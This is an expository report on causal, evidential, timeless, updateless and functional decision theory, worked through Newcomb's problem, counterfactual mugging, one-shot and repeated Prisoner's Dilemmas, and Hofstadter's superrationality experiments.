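# Why updateless and timeless decision theories can outperform causal decision theory in repeated and bargaining settings

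## The decision theories and the three ways of passing up payoff

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm or computer program, should choose when it does not know for certain what each option will lead to. Two versions, causal and evidential, have divided philosophers since the 1970s. A third family, the logical decision theories, developed mostly after 2009 among writers on the online forum LessWrong and includes timeless, updateless and functional decision theory. Agents that follow these theories sometimes turn down a gain that a follower of causal decision theory would take. Defenders argue that such an agent may finish richer than one that takes the gain, because other people and programs can often foresee how an agent decides and treat it accordingly.

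### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

On all of these theories the agent maximises expected utility. It gives each possible outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome (the utility), multiplies the number by the probability of getting the outcome if it takes a given act, and adds up the products. For an act *a* and outcomes *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o*ⱼ if *a*) × U(*o*ⱼ)

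The agent takes the act with the highest total. The probabilities have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely.

The theories differ over what "if" means in the formula. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would indicate the highest expected utility once the agent learned of it. Both rules give the same answer in the student's case, since studying both causes a pass and is a sign of one.

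They prescribe different choices in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An open box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the closed one. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a version in which a predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already made her forecast and left. She put the million in the closed box only if she expected the agent to take that box alone.

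Let dollars stand for utility. An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence about the forecast. Taking the closed box alone is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so it takes only the closed box. A CDT agent reasons that its choice can't change what is in the closed box. If *p* is its probability that the million is already inside, the closed box alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so it takes both. Philosophers call an act dominant when, like this one, it does better whatever the state of the rest of the world.

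*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that EDT agents almost always become millionaires in this problem, while CDT agents almost never do. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor is simply rewarding irrational people.

EDT also has a problem case. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines a gene that makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also fond of chewing gum. Gum protects against the abscesses whether or not someone has the gene. Among carriers, 89% of those who chew die, against 99% of those who don't; among everyone else the figures are 8% and 11%. But chewing suggests that the chewer has the gene, so the EDT agent, on the usual reading, avoids gum and loses the protection. (Some defenders of EDT dispute that reading, with an argument that would also have the agent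 take both of Newcomb's boxes.) The CDT agent chews. To get the best result in both problems, an agent would have to leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem and chew the gum in this one, and neither standard theory recommends both.

### Choosing the output of a computation

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is Eliezer Yudkowsky's attempt at such a rule. Under TDT, an agent should decide as if it were determining the output of the abstract computation it runs, wherever that computation occurs. In a 2009 post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he illustrated the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both working out 123 × 456. Someone who sees 56,088 on the Martian display knows what the Venusian display shows before any signal could have travelled between them. The displays match because both calculators perform the same calculation, without either affecting the other.

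A good predictor and the agent are like the two calculators, because to forecast the choice she has to work through the agent's reasoning, or something that reliably gives the same answer. The TDT agent therefore treats the forecast as varying with its own conclusion, instead of holding it fixed while comparing choices. If its reasoning ends in "closed box only", the predictor's model gives the same answer and the agent gets $1,000,000, whereas if it ends in "both", the agent gets $1,000. So it takes only the closed box and leaves the $1,000. The gene for throat abscesses contains no model of anyone's reasoning and would be present or absent whatever the agent concluded, so the TDT agent chews the gum.

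Yudkowsky also claimed that TDT agents could cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. This would give a formal basis to superrationality, Douglas Hofstadter's rule that players should assume, when choosing, that all equally rational players facing the same problem will choose alike.

A computation has only one output, so to weigh its options the agent must imagine the computation giving an output that may be logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities, which leaves a gap in the theory. In simple cases, where the other party is an exact copy or a reliable predictor, it is clear enough what should change along with the decision. It is much less clear when the other party only partly resembles the agent.

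### Counterfactual mugging and the choice of a policy

A TDT agent still reasons from what it has seen. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case where this matters. Omega, an honest being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails.

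Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. After the toss, paying costs $100 and gains nothing. Omega will never come back, so the agent has no reputation to protect.

After seeing tails, CDT and EDT agents both keep their money, though both would have promised to pay if asked early enough. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an EDT agent will promise at any time before it learns how the coin fell. A CDT agent will promise only before Omega copies it to make the prediction, because after that the promise can no longer cause Omega to predict payment.

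The TDT agent also refuses to pay. It considers what follows from its computation's output everywhere, but it has already updated on tails, so its expected-value calculation no longer includes the branch with the $10,000. LessWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory* treats this as the theory's basic mistake. LessWrong's older *Counterfactual mugging* page calls the TDT answer undefined, so it is safer to read the refusal as a consequence of the updating step than as Yudkowsky's verdict on the case. In 2009, Yudkowsky acknowledged that Nesov and Wei Dai might have solved a problem that TDT left open.

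The solution was updateless decision theory (UDT), on which an agent follows the policy that was best before it made its observations. A policy specifies what to do after each possible observation. Dai, another LessWrong writer, saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish TDT soon and set out UDT as an alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory* in August 2009 (Dai 2009). A UDT agent pictures the world as a program that calls the agent's own code at various points. It chooses the output that would give the best overall result across the whole program, including the branches that its observations seem to rule out. In the mugging, the output "pay" costs $100 at one point of the program and brings in $10,000 at another, so the UDT agent pays.

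Paying can be the better policy even if Omega's forecasts are imperfect. If Omega forecasts correctly with probability *q*, the policy of paying is worth −$50 + *q* × $5,000 and the policy of refusing is worth (1 − *q*) × $5,000, so paying is better whenever *q* exceeds 50.5%. The answer is more sensitive to which beings the agent expected to meet. A commenter under Nesov's post invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If the agent's prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is above about one in three, refusing becomes the better policy. The policy that is best before the observations always depends on the agent's prior, so an agent with a bad prior gets a bad policy.

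Dai's first version, from 2009, had a flaw that matters for coordination. Suppose an agent sees the result of a coin flip and chooses either $10 or $20, but gets paid only if it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. The 2009 agent chooses an action only for the result it sees. If it expects that it would have chosen $10 on the other result, its best choice is also $10, so it gets the smaller sum. In February 2010, Dai changed the rule so that the agent compares complete policies, which specify a choice for each result. The agent then chooses $20 either way, because that policy pays more than any other.

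Functional decision theory (FDT) came last, in 2017, as Yudkowsky and Soares's successor to TDT. An FDT agent asks which output of its decision function has the best result. Yudkowsky and Soares meant FDT partly to state what TDT and UDT have in common. According to LessWrong, they invited Dai to be a co-author, and he declined because he wanted UDT to stay closer to EDT than their causal style of reasoning allowed. In the 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly describe the agent as choosing actions, but a footnote gives the version they prefer, in which it chooses policies. MacDermott and colleagues use the policy version in their definition, so their FDT agent computes the value of a decision rule and does not condition on what it has observed.

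| Theory | What the agent imagines changing | Does it update on its observation first? | Newcomb's problem | Mugging, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Its act and what the act causes | Yes | Takes both boxes | Refuses |
| EDT | Its act, read as evidence | Yes | Takes the closed box | Refuses |
| TDT | The output of its computation | Yes | Takes the closed box | Refuses |
| UDT | Its whole policy | No | Takes the closed box | Pays |
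| FDT | The output of its decision function | No, in the policy form | Takes the closed box | Pays, in the policy form |

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of two players whose interests partly clash. Unlike a predictor who fills boxes, each player has interests of their own. Each chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Here are the payoffs, with the row player's first.

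| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Defecting earns 2 more than cooperating whether the other player cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (2 against 0), so it is dominant, as taking both boxes is in Newcomb's problem. David Lewis observed in 1979 that a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins is a Newcomb problem for each of them, with the twin's choice in place of the closed box.

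A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual defection is one, since a player who switches to cooperation drops from 2 to 0. Mutual cooperation isn't, because either player can switch to defection and go from 3 to 5. One player defecting while the other cooperates isn't an equilibrium either, because the cooperator can defect and go from 0 to 2. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and each player gets 2.

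The Pareto boundary consists of the outcomes in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Mutual cooperation lies on it. The two lopsided outcomes do too, even though they are unfair, because any change from 5 and 0 hurts the player who has 5. Mutual defection is the only outcome below the boundary, since both players would prefer the 3 each they get from mutual cooperation. It is also the only outcome in which neither player can gain by switching alone.

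### Sparing a cooperator, refusing an offer, settling for less

"Leaving payoff unclaimed" can mean three different things in these games, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

An agent can pass up payoff by sparing a cooperator. It expects the other player to cooperate and could get 5 by defecting, but it cooperates and gets 3. The agent gives up 2 points, but the other player gets 3 instead of 0, so the total rises from 5 to 6.

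An agent can pass up payoff by refusing a positive offer. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither player gets anything. A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 and costs the proposer $8. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* lists refusing bad bargains in this game, along with paying the counterfactual mugger, as typical of updateless agents.

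An agent can also settle below the Pareto boundary, accepting an outcome when another available one would be better for both sides. A logical decision theorist might do this on purpose in a negotiation, so that the other side gains nothing by demanding more than a fair share. The complaint about unclaimed value also applies to CDT agents, since two of them in a single Prisoner's Dilemma get 2 each when they could have gotten 3 each.

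An argument for one of these ways of passing up payoff need not carry over to the others. Twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma face mirror-image choices, so each can reason as if settling both. A proposer and a responder face different choices, so thinking alike doesn't by itself produce a fair offer. Refusal benefits the responder only if the proposer predicts it and offers more as a result. But refusal can be part of a Nash equilibrium, while cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma cannot. If the responder's policy is to refuse anything under $5 and the proposer offers $5, neither gains by changing strategy alone. Settling below the boundary leaves both parties poorer unless it changes what the other side demands.

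The central claim for the logical theories is that agents who predictably pass up certain payoffs get more in expectation than agents who take every payoff within reach, because others foresee how each agent will decide and act on that prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the argument from utility. The central objection is that the extra payoff is certain to be there when the agent chooses, so an agent that leaves it does worse than it could have done, however rich such agents tend to be. Wolfgang Schwarz makes this objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*, using a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent.

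## Cooperating once with a player who reasons alike

A player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with a stranger has no reputation to protect and no later round in which anyone could reciprocate. Any reason she has to cooperate must come from what the two players have in common. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) argued that a shared ability to reason is enough to justify cooperating. The book reprints the 1983 *Scientific American* columns in which he made the argument and tested it on his friends and readers.

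### The argument from shared reasoning

Twenty players each send in a single letter, C or D, which counts as their move against each of the other nineteen. The payoffs match the table above, in dollars, except that mutual defection pays each player $1 instead of $2. Each player gets 19 × $3 = $57 if everyone sends C, and $19 if everyone sends D.

1. The players all face the same situation, know the same things about it and decide by reasoning alone.
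2. A valid argument is valid for everyone. Two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 both get 39, though neither influences the other. So if reasoning settles what to send, it settles it the same way for all twenty.
3. The result will therefore be twenty Cs or twenty Ds.
4. Each player prefers $57 to $19, so the reasoning ends in C.

Each player must be rational, and must also count on the others to be rational, to count on this in turn, and so on without end. Hofstadter called such players superrational.

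He thought the argument held even if the other nineteen answers were already sealed in envelopes. Someone who is about to write 49 as the answer to 507 ÷ 13, but notices the mistake and writes 39, now expects the other envelopes to contain 39 too, without thinking that her correction changed what was in them.

But the first three steps fit D as well as C. As Hofstadter says, if reasoning led to D, everyone would arrive at D. Only the comparison of $57 with $19 favours C, and it treats both results as possible, although perfect reasoners could reach only one of them.

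Superrational players need not always cooperate outright, because they may do better to randomise. Take the two-player game with this report's usual payoffs, and let both players cooperate with the same probability *p*. Each then expects

3*p*² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + 2(1 − *p*)² = 2 + *p*,

which is highest when *p* = 1. But if defecting against a cooperator paid 10 instead of 5, each would expect 2 + 6*p* − 5*p*². The best common rule would then be to cooperate 60% of the time, for an expected 3.8 each.

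In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, the players' only hope of winning is to randomise. An oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, any of whom may reply by telegram. If exactly one telegram arrives, its sender gets $1 billion. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. The players don't know who the others are, and the winner isn't allowed to share the money.

If all twenty players send a telegram, or none do, nobody wins. So each should send one with some probability *p*. The chance that exactly one telegram arrives is 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹, which is greatest at *p* = 1/20. Each player therefore rolls a twenty-sided die and sends a telegram only if a chosen number comes up. Somebody then wins about 38% of the time, so each player has about a 1.9% chance of winning.

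A player whose number doesn't come up is certain to get nothing by staying silent, and so seems to have no reason not to send the telegram anyway. Hofstadter answered that anyone who would do so never really decided to obey the die. The case resembles the counterfactual mugging, because obeying the die is worth about $19 million to each player before the roll but nothing after a bad roll. The superrational player still obeys it, as a UDT agent would.

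### What his friends and readers did

Hofstadter put the twenty-player game to his friends, with prize money from the magazine. He asked them to choose without consulting anyone and to aim only to win as much money as possible for themselves. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector got $43 and each cooperator got $15.

A defector who had switched to C would have got $18 from the six cooperators, so each defector gained $25 by defecting, given what everyone else did. But each also got $14 less than if all twenty had cooperated. The size of that shortfall depends heavily on the payoff for mutual defection. If it had been $2, the fourteen defectors would have got $56 each, $1 less than if everyone had cooperated.

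Several of the defectors gave the dominance argument. One, Sidney Nagel, lost sleep over the choice but defected because his answer wouldn't affect anyone else's. None of the cooperators Hofstadter quotes used his argument. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather have bought the Brooklyn Bridge than sold it, another friend didn't want to appear in an international magazine as a defector, and a third tossed a coin.

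Scott Buresh came closest to superrationality. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and estimated that six or seven people would cooperate. He then calculated that defecting against such a group would pay about three times as much as cooperating, so he defected. He had used his own inclinations as evidence of what the others would do, but didn't treat his final decision the same way.

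This experiment is better evidence about how people reason than about how they should. Hofstadter was dismayed by the result and wished his letter had stressed how rational the players were. But if the friends didn't reason as he did, the argument's first premise didn't hold for them. A superrational player who knew this would have had no reason to expect the other answers to match hers, so she could reasonably have defected.

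His second test, the Luring Lottery, let anyone enter as many times as they liked by writing a number on a postcard. The chance of winning rose in proportion to that number, but the prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. Hofstadter guessed that about 10,000 people had read the column closely. If each of them had rolled a 6,667-sided die and entered once only if it landed on one chosen face, the magazine would have received one or two entries, and the expected prize would have been nearly $520,000.

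More than 2,000 postcards and letters came in. Of these, 1,133 asked for one entry, 33 asked for a million and 14 asked for a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). Some readers defined numbers so large that Hofstadter couldn't tell who had asked for the most. The prize came to practically nothing. Even the people who entered once were not cooperating in his sense, since their 1,133 entries alone would have cut the prize to about $883.

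We can't tell from the count how many readers were superrational, because anyone who rolled the die and lost would have sent no entry, though a few wrote in to say that this had happened to them. The count does show how badly superrationality can work in a large group, where one entry of a googolplex reduces the prize to almost nothing no matter how many others don't enter.

Doubt about the others can be just as damaging, even when nobody is tempted to exploit them. The mathematician Bob Wolf suggested a game in which each of twenty people may press a button for a sure $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is worth more than $100 on average only if there is more than a 10% chance that all nineteen others hold back. If they decide independently, each must be at least 89% likely to do so. Hofstadter described how a small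 doubt could grow as each player realises that the others must have the same doubt, and he thought clever players might be the quickest to talk themselves into pressing.

### Two copies of one program

Suppose instead that the players are two copies of one deterministic program, running in separate rooms on identical inputs. The program always gives the same output for those inputs, so both copies will make the same choice, without any further assumption that they reason alike.

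Yudkowsky and Soares call the connection between the copies subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems that compute the same function both depend on that function, as the calculators on Mars and Venus do. A coincidental similarity doesn't create this dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have made the one in Tokyo green.

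An FDT agent lets everything that depends on its decision function vary with the function's output and holds everything else fixed. If the output is "cooperate", both copies cooperate and each gets 3. If it is "defect", both defect and each gets 2. The agent doesn't consider the outcomes where one copy gets 5 and the other gets 0, because the same function would have to return two different outputs for the same input. It cooperates because 3 is more than 2, and a TDT agent does so for the same reason.

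A CDT agent treats its twin's choice as fixed, so it follows the dominance argument and defects. Its twin reasons the same way, so each gets 2.

Suppose the CDT agent has worked out that its twin will defect, so it expects 0 from cooperating. If it cooperated once out of curiosity, its twin would do the same, and the agent would get 3. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Newcomb's problem, and counts it in TDT's favour that a TDT agent can test its predictions by trying the other option. He also gives the causal theorist a reply, which is that the proper test is for an outside force to make the choice for one player only. In the twins' game, a copy forced to cooperate this way would get 0. Each side is right about its own experiment, and they disagree about which experiment is more like making a decision.

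An EDT agent also cooperates with its twin, because its own cooperation is evidence that the twin cooperated too. This reason applies in more cases than the FDT agent's. Suppose a mineral in the water makes people in some towns prone to cooperate, and a player knows only that she and her opponent drink from the same supply. On the usual reading of EDT, she should cooperate if the correlation is strong enough. An FDT agent would defect, because the mineral is in the water whatever she concludes, just as the gene for throat abscesses is present whether or not its carrier chews gum.

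### When the other player is only probably a copy

Players seldom know for certain that they face a copy. Yudkowsky deals with this by adding a variable to the agent's model of the world that says which computation the other player is running, and giving each possibility a probability. Suppose that the other player runs the agent's own computation with probability *q*. Otherwise it acts independently and cooperates with probability *r*. Then

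EU(cooperate) = 3*q* + (1 − *q*) × 3*r*

EU(defect) = 2*q* + (1 − *q*) × (2 + 3*r*)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *q* − 2(1 − *q*), or 3*q* − 2, so cooperating is better when *q* is above 2/3.

The independent players' rate of cooperation, *r*, drops out of the comparison because cooperating against an independent player earns 2 less than defecting, whether that player cooperates or defects. Against a copy, cooperating earns 1 more than defecting (3 instead of 2). So the agent needs to know how likely it is to be facing a copy, but not how often independent players cooperate.

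| Chance of facing a copy | Independent players | Expected from cooperating | Expected from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Always defect | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 50% | Always cooperate | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 2/3 | Always defect | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2/3 | Always cooperate | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 90% | Always defect | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 90% | Always cooperate | 3.0 | 2.3 |

With other payoffs, the threshold can be quite different and can depend on *r*. In a two-player game with Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating against an independent player scores 2 less than defecting if that player cooperates, but only 1 less if it defects. The threshold is then (1 + *r*)/(3 + *r*), which rises from 1/3 when independent players always defect to 1/2 when they always cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate FDT with a twin game in which mutual cooperation pays $1,000,000 each and mutual defection $1,000 each, while a player who defects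 against a cooperator gets $1,001,000 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. In that game, a 0.1% chance of facing a copy is enough to justify cooperating. Cooperating is harder to justify in a game where the gain from cooperating together is about as large as the gain from defecting alone.

*q* also cannot be inferred from how often two players have chosen alike alone. Two players who always defect for unrelated reasons match every time, yet *q* is zero. If independent players cooperate half the time, a *q* of 2/3 produces matching choices in five games out of six.

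### Similar but unequal procedures

The calculation above treats every other player as either an exact copy or a player who acts independently. Most pairs of similar players, such as two people who have read the same books or two programs that different teams built to the same design, are neither. The calculation therefore leaves open how alike two procedures must be before one decision determines what both do.

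Taken strictly, FDT seems to require the two players to be exactly alike for cooperation, at least as far as this choice is concerned, because programs that differ in even one output compute different functions. Suppose that two agents try to follow FDT but neither can compute exactly what it recommends. One estimates expected utilities from random samples, and the other uses rules of thumb. When either agent imagines its own function giving a different output, nothing in its model makes the other agent's output change too. So it holds the other's act fixed and defects, like a CDT agent. There are so many ways to approximate a theory that the chance of both agents using the same one is unlikely to reach 2/3.

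The two agents' choices may still be strongly correlated, because both agents are approximating the same ideal. But the ideal is then a common cause, like the gene in the throat abscess problem, and neither choice influences the other. An agent that ignores such a correlation when deciding whether to chew gum needs a reason to take one into account here.

Yudkowsky lets an agent treat two computations as one if it knows they will give the same answer in the case at hand, even if their code differs. When a predictor runs only a rough simulation of the agent, Yudkowsky adds an arrow to the model from the agent's computation to the simulation. He calls this a pragmatic solution and says it would have to be abandoned if it led an agent to imagine worlds that the agent could tell were inconsistent. The arrow makes sense for a predictor, because the predictor is simulating the agent, but it is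 harder to justify between two agents when neither is modelling the other.

A defender of FDT can reply that the Prisoner's Dilemma is an easy problem. Two agents that would disagree about hard cases might both get the ideal answer to this one, and for problems like this they would be running the same computation. That seems plausible for some pairs of programs. But then whether the agent cooperates depends on how finely it divides its reasoning into separate computations, and FDT has no agreed rule for making that division.

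Using conditional probabilities instead gives a version of UDT closer to the one Dai wanted. The agent estimates the probability *a* that the other player cooperates given that the agent's own computation outputs "cooperate", and the probability *b* that the other player cooperates given that the agent's outputs "defect". Cooperating is worth 3*a* and defecting is worth 2 + 3*b*, so the agent cooperates when *a* − *b* is above 2/3. For a mixture of copies and independent players, *a* − *b* equals *q*, so the threshold is the same as before, but the rule also covers players who are only similar to the agent.

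To see how much similarity is needed, suppose the agent initially thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend cooperating or defecting. Each player independently follows the recommendation with probability *s* and otherwise does the opposite. Then *a* − *b* = (2*s* − 1)², and the agent cooperates if *s* is above about 91%. Two players who approximate the theory this well would therefore get 3 each, compared with 2 each if they used strict logical counterfactuals.

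In this version, an agent that already knows what the ideal theory recommends gets no further evidence from its own output about what the other player will do. In the model just given, *a* then equals *b* and the agent defects, however accurate both players are. So the agent can cooperate only if it is unsure of the right answer until it decides. Conditional probabilities also bring back the gum problem, where acting on a correlation appears to be a mistake. They still seem the better tool for players who are similar without being identical, but they don't settle which correlations a decision should take into account.

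### Unequal choices and dependency equilibria

The game theorist Ken Binmore objects to the twins argument even when the players really are alike. He accepts that two rational players in a symmetrical game will choose the same act, but he argues that a player must work out which act is rational before drawing that conclusion. To do so, she must compare all the acts open to her, including those that would make her choice differ from her twin's. The argument for cooperation rules out the unequal outcomes before looking for the best act. When those outcomes are included, mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium.

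This is a strong reply to Hofstadter's original argument, because his friends were free to choose differently from one another, and they did. It is weaker against two copies of a deterministic program, which always make the same choice when given the same inputs. Binmore's defender can say that every outcome except the actual one is impossible for such a program, so impossibility can't be a reason to ignore the unequal outcomes while comparing the equal ones. A TDT agent does have to imagine impossible worlds, but Yudkowsky argues that before it has finished deciding, it can tell that the copies won't differ but not whether mutual cooperation or mutual defection is the impossible outcome.

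That answer works for copies. For players who might differ, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, whom Yudkowsky and Soares list among those with ideas like FDT, looked for a way to keep cooperation within game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, the players' choices are statistically independent. Spohn dropped that condition and defined a dependency equilibrium as a joint probability distribution over the players' choices in which every act a player might take has the highest expected utility for that player, where each act's expected utility is conditional on the player taking it.

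Suppose that both players cooperate with probability 5/12, both defect with probability 5/12, and each of the two unequal outcomes has probability 1/12. A player who cooperates then has a 5/6 chance of meeting a cooperator and an expected payoff of 2.5. A player who defects has a 1/6 chance of meeting a cooperator and the same expected payoff. Neither act is better, so this is a dependency equilibrium. The calculation still includes the unequal outcomes that Binmore wanted to keep, though the correlation makes them rare.

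Mutual cooperation with probability 1 also qualifies as an equilibrium, although the expected utility of defecting is undefined if defection never happens. Spohn's definition handles this by treating the equilibrium as the limit of distributions in which every outcome has positive probability. If, in those distributions, each player's rare defections nearly always coincide with the other's, defecting has an expected utility of about 2 and cooperating about 3, so cooperating is best.

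Every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, including mutual defection. The concept is therefore consistent with cooperation but doesn't favor it over defection, just as the first three steps of the argument from shared reasoning fit twenty Ds as well as twenty Cs. The definition also doesn't explain why two players' choices should depend on each other strongly enough to support cooperation. Two copies' choices do because they run the same program, but strangers need some other source of dependence, such as the ability of their programs to check each other's code before they play.

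## What repetition changes, and what it leaves to the decision theory

Players who will meet again don't need to reason alike to cooperate, because each can make her next move depend on the other's last one. Cooperating now can then cause the other player to cooperate later, and a CDT agent takes all the effects of its act into account. In a game with no known end, two CDT agents can therefore cooperate in every round.

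### Grim trigger and the folk theorem

Suppose that after each round the players go on to another with probability δ. The calculation is the same if the game never ends but each player values a payoff one round away at only δ times its size, so economists call δ the discount factor. Both players follow a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then always defect. A player who keeps cooperating expects

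3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A player who defects now gets 5 in this round and 2 in every later one, because the other player never cooperates again:

5 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ gives 3 for cooperating and 5 − 3δ for defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when δ is 2/3 or more. Equivalently, defecting gains 2 at once and loses 1 in each later round, so a player should cooperate if she expects at least two more rounds. The threat is credible because once both players expect permanent defection, neither gains by cooperating alone.

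A CDT agent that follows grim trigger gives up 2 points in the current round when it cooperates with a cooperator instead of defecting. It does so because it expects to gain more than that in later rounds, so it gives up nothing over the game as a whole.

Grim trigger can support many other bargains. The general result, called the folk theorem, covers any pair of average payoffs that the players could produce by some mixture of the four outcomes and that gives each of them more than 2, the amount a player can always secure by defecting. If δ is high enough, some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game yields that pair. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, point out that this includes extortion. One player might threaten to defect forever unless the other lets herself be exploited in every tenth round. With δ close to 1, the exploiter then averages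 about 3.2 per round and the victim about 2.7. The victim goes along because refusing would leave her with 2. The exploiter could demand this in almost a third of the rounds, averaging nearly 3.67, and the victim would still do better by accepting.

Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium, whatever δ is. CDT recommends the best response to the other player's expected behavior, so two CDT agents that expect defection will defect forever, and their expectations will be correct. Breitmoser (2012), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, reports that laboratory subjects start to cooperate predictably only at a discount factor well above the one at which grim trigger becomes an equilibrium, which suggests that the existence of a cooperative equilibrium isn't enough to make people cooperate. Uncertainty about the other player would explain such a gap. With the payoffs used here, a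 player who thinks the other is equally likely to follow grim trigger or always defect needs a δ of at least 4/5, instead of 2/3, for cooperation to be worthwhile.

### A known last round

Now suppose both players know that the game lasts exactly four rounds. In round four, there is no later round to influence, so a CDT agent defects. In round three, both players know that they will defect in round four whatever happens now, so cooperating can't earn them anything later and they defect again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to round two and then to round one. It requires common knowledge of rationality, meaning that each player is rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows, and so on. Two CDT agents in this position each get 2 per round, for a total of 8 each.

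Two copies of one TDT or UDT program get 12 points each over four rounds. If they have cooperated for three rounds, they enter the fourth with identical histories, so they cooperate again for the same reason as in a single game. Backward induction therefore fails at its first step, which requires defection in the last round. Over *N* rounds, the copies get 3*N* points each, while the CDT agents get 2*N*.

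In the last round, an agent who is unsure whether it faces a copy still needs that probability to be above 2/3 to justify cooperating, but earlier rounds can raise it. Suppose the agent starts at 50% and believes that any player who isn't a copy tosses a fair coin in each round. After three rounds of matching choices, the probability rises to 8/9, which is enough. But matching is much weaker evidence if the alternative is a player who follows grim trigger, since that player would also have cooperated three times.

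Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, challenged backward induction with a game of exactly 100 rounds between humanity and a machine that values only paperclips. Each round puts human lives at stake on one side and paperclips on the other. He asked whether the rational course for both was really to defect 100 times. In the comments, he wrote that his own rule was to cooperate with the machine if it would take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem with him as the predictor. This rule applies to every round, including the last. If the machine did not behave as he expected, he might switch to Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move.

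One commenter argued that cooperation needn't unravel from the last round if the machine decides the same way he does, because it will then start defecting in the same round as he does. With this report's payoffs, two players who both defect in the last *k* rounds get 300 − *k* each, so the best value of *k* is zero. Another commenter suggested judging complete policies at the start of the game instead of reasoning backwards from its end. But judging policies alone doesn't help a CDT agent that treats the other player's policy as fixed. Its best reply to "cooperate until round 100, then defect" is to defect from round 99, and the unravelling begins again. Believing that the other player's policy will match one's own stops the unravelling.

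That belief is easy to defend for copies, but humans and a paperclip machine were not built from the same program. One reply was that two minds might share a decision procedure but have different values. This is essentially Yudkowsky's condition, and he didn't claim to know that the machine met it. Several readers objected instead that he had attacked a straw man. They said orthodox game theorists already expect cooperation in long games, because real players are never quite certain about each other.

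### Reputation under slight doubt

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, worked out how little doubt about the other player is needed for cooperation. In their model, one player, Column, thinks the other, Row, is probably an ordinary rational player but assigns a small probability *q* to Row being able to play only Tit for Tat.

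1. If Row ever defects after Column has cooperated, he reveals that he isn't bound to Tit for Tat. Backward induction then applies, and both defect for the rest of the game.
2. With *n* rounds left, Column can try cooperating until Row first defects. Compared with constant defection, this gains her 1 point per round if Row is bound to Tit for Tat, and costs her at most 2 points if he isn't. On average she gains at least *qn* − 2, which is positive at *q* = 10% once more than 20 rounds remain.
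3. A rational Row who imitates Tit for Tat always finishes within 5 points of Column. So when enough rounds remain, he gets more by imitating it than by taking 5 once and 2 thereafter.

With the payoffs used here, their formula implies that Row imitates Tit for Tat whenever more than 14/*q* + 2 rounds remain, which is 142 rounds at *q* = 10%. The upper limit on the number of rounds in which anyone defects depends on *q* but not on the length of the game. In equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for both players, a game of 1,000 rounds at the same *q* would begin with roughly 850 rounds of unbroken cooperation.

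Even this bound understates how long cooperation should last. Kreps and colleagues note that, in an example where Column is certain to face Tit for Tat, defection should occur only in the final round, but their bound allows it in the last ten.

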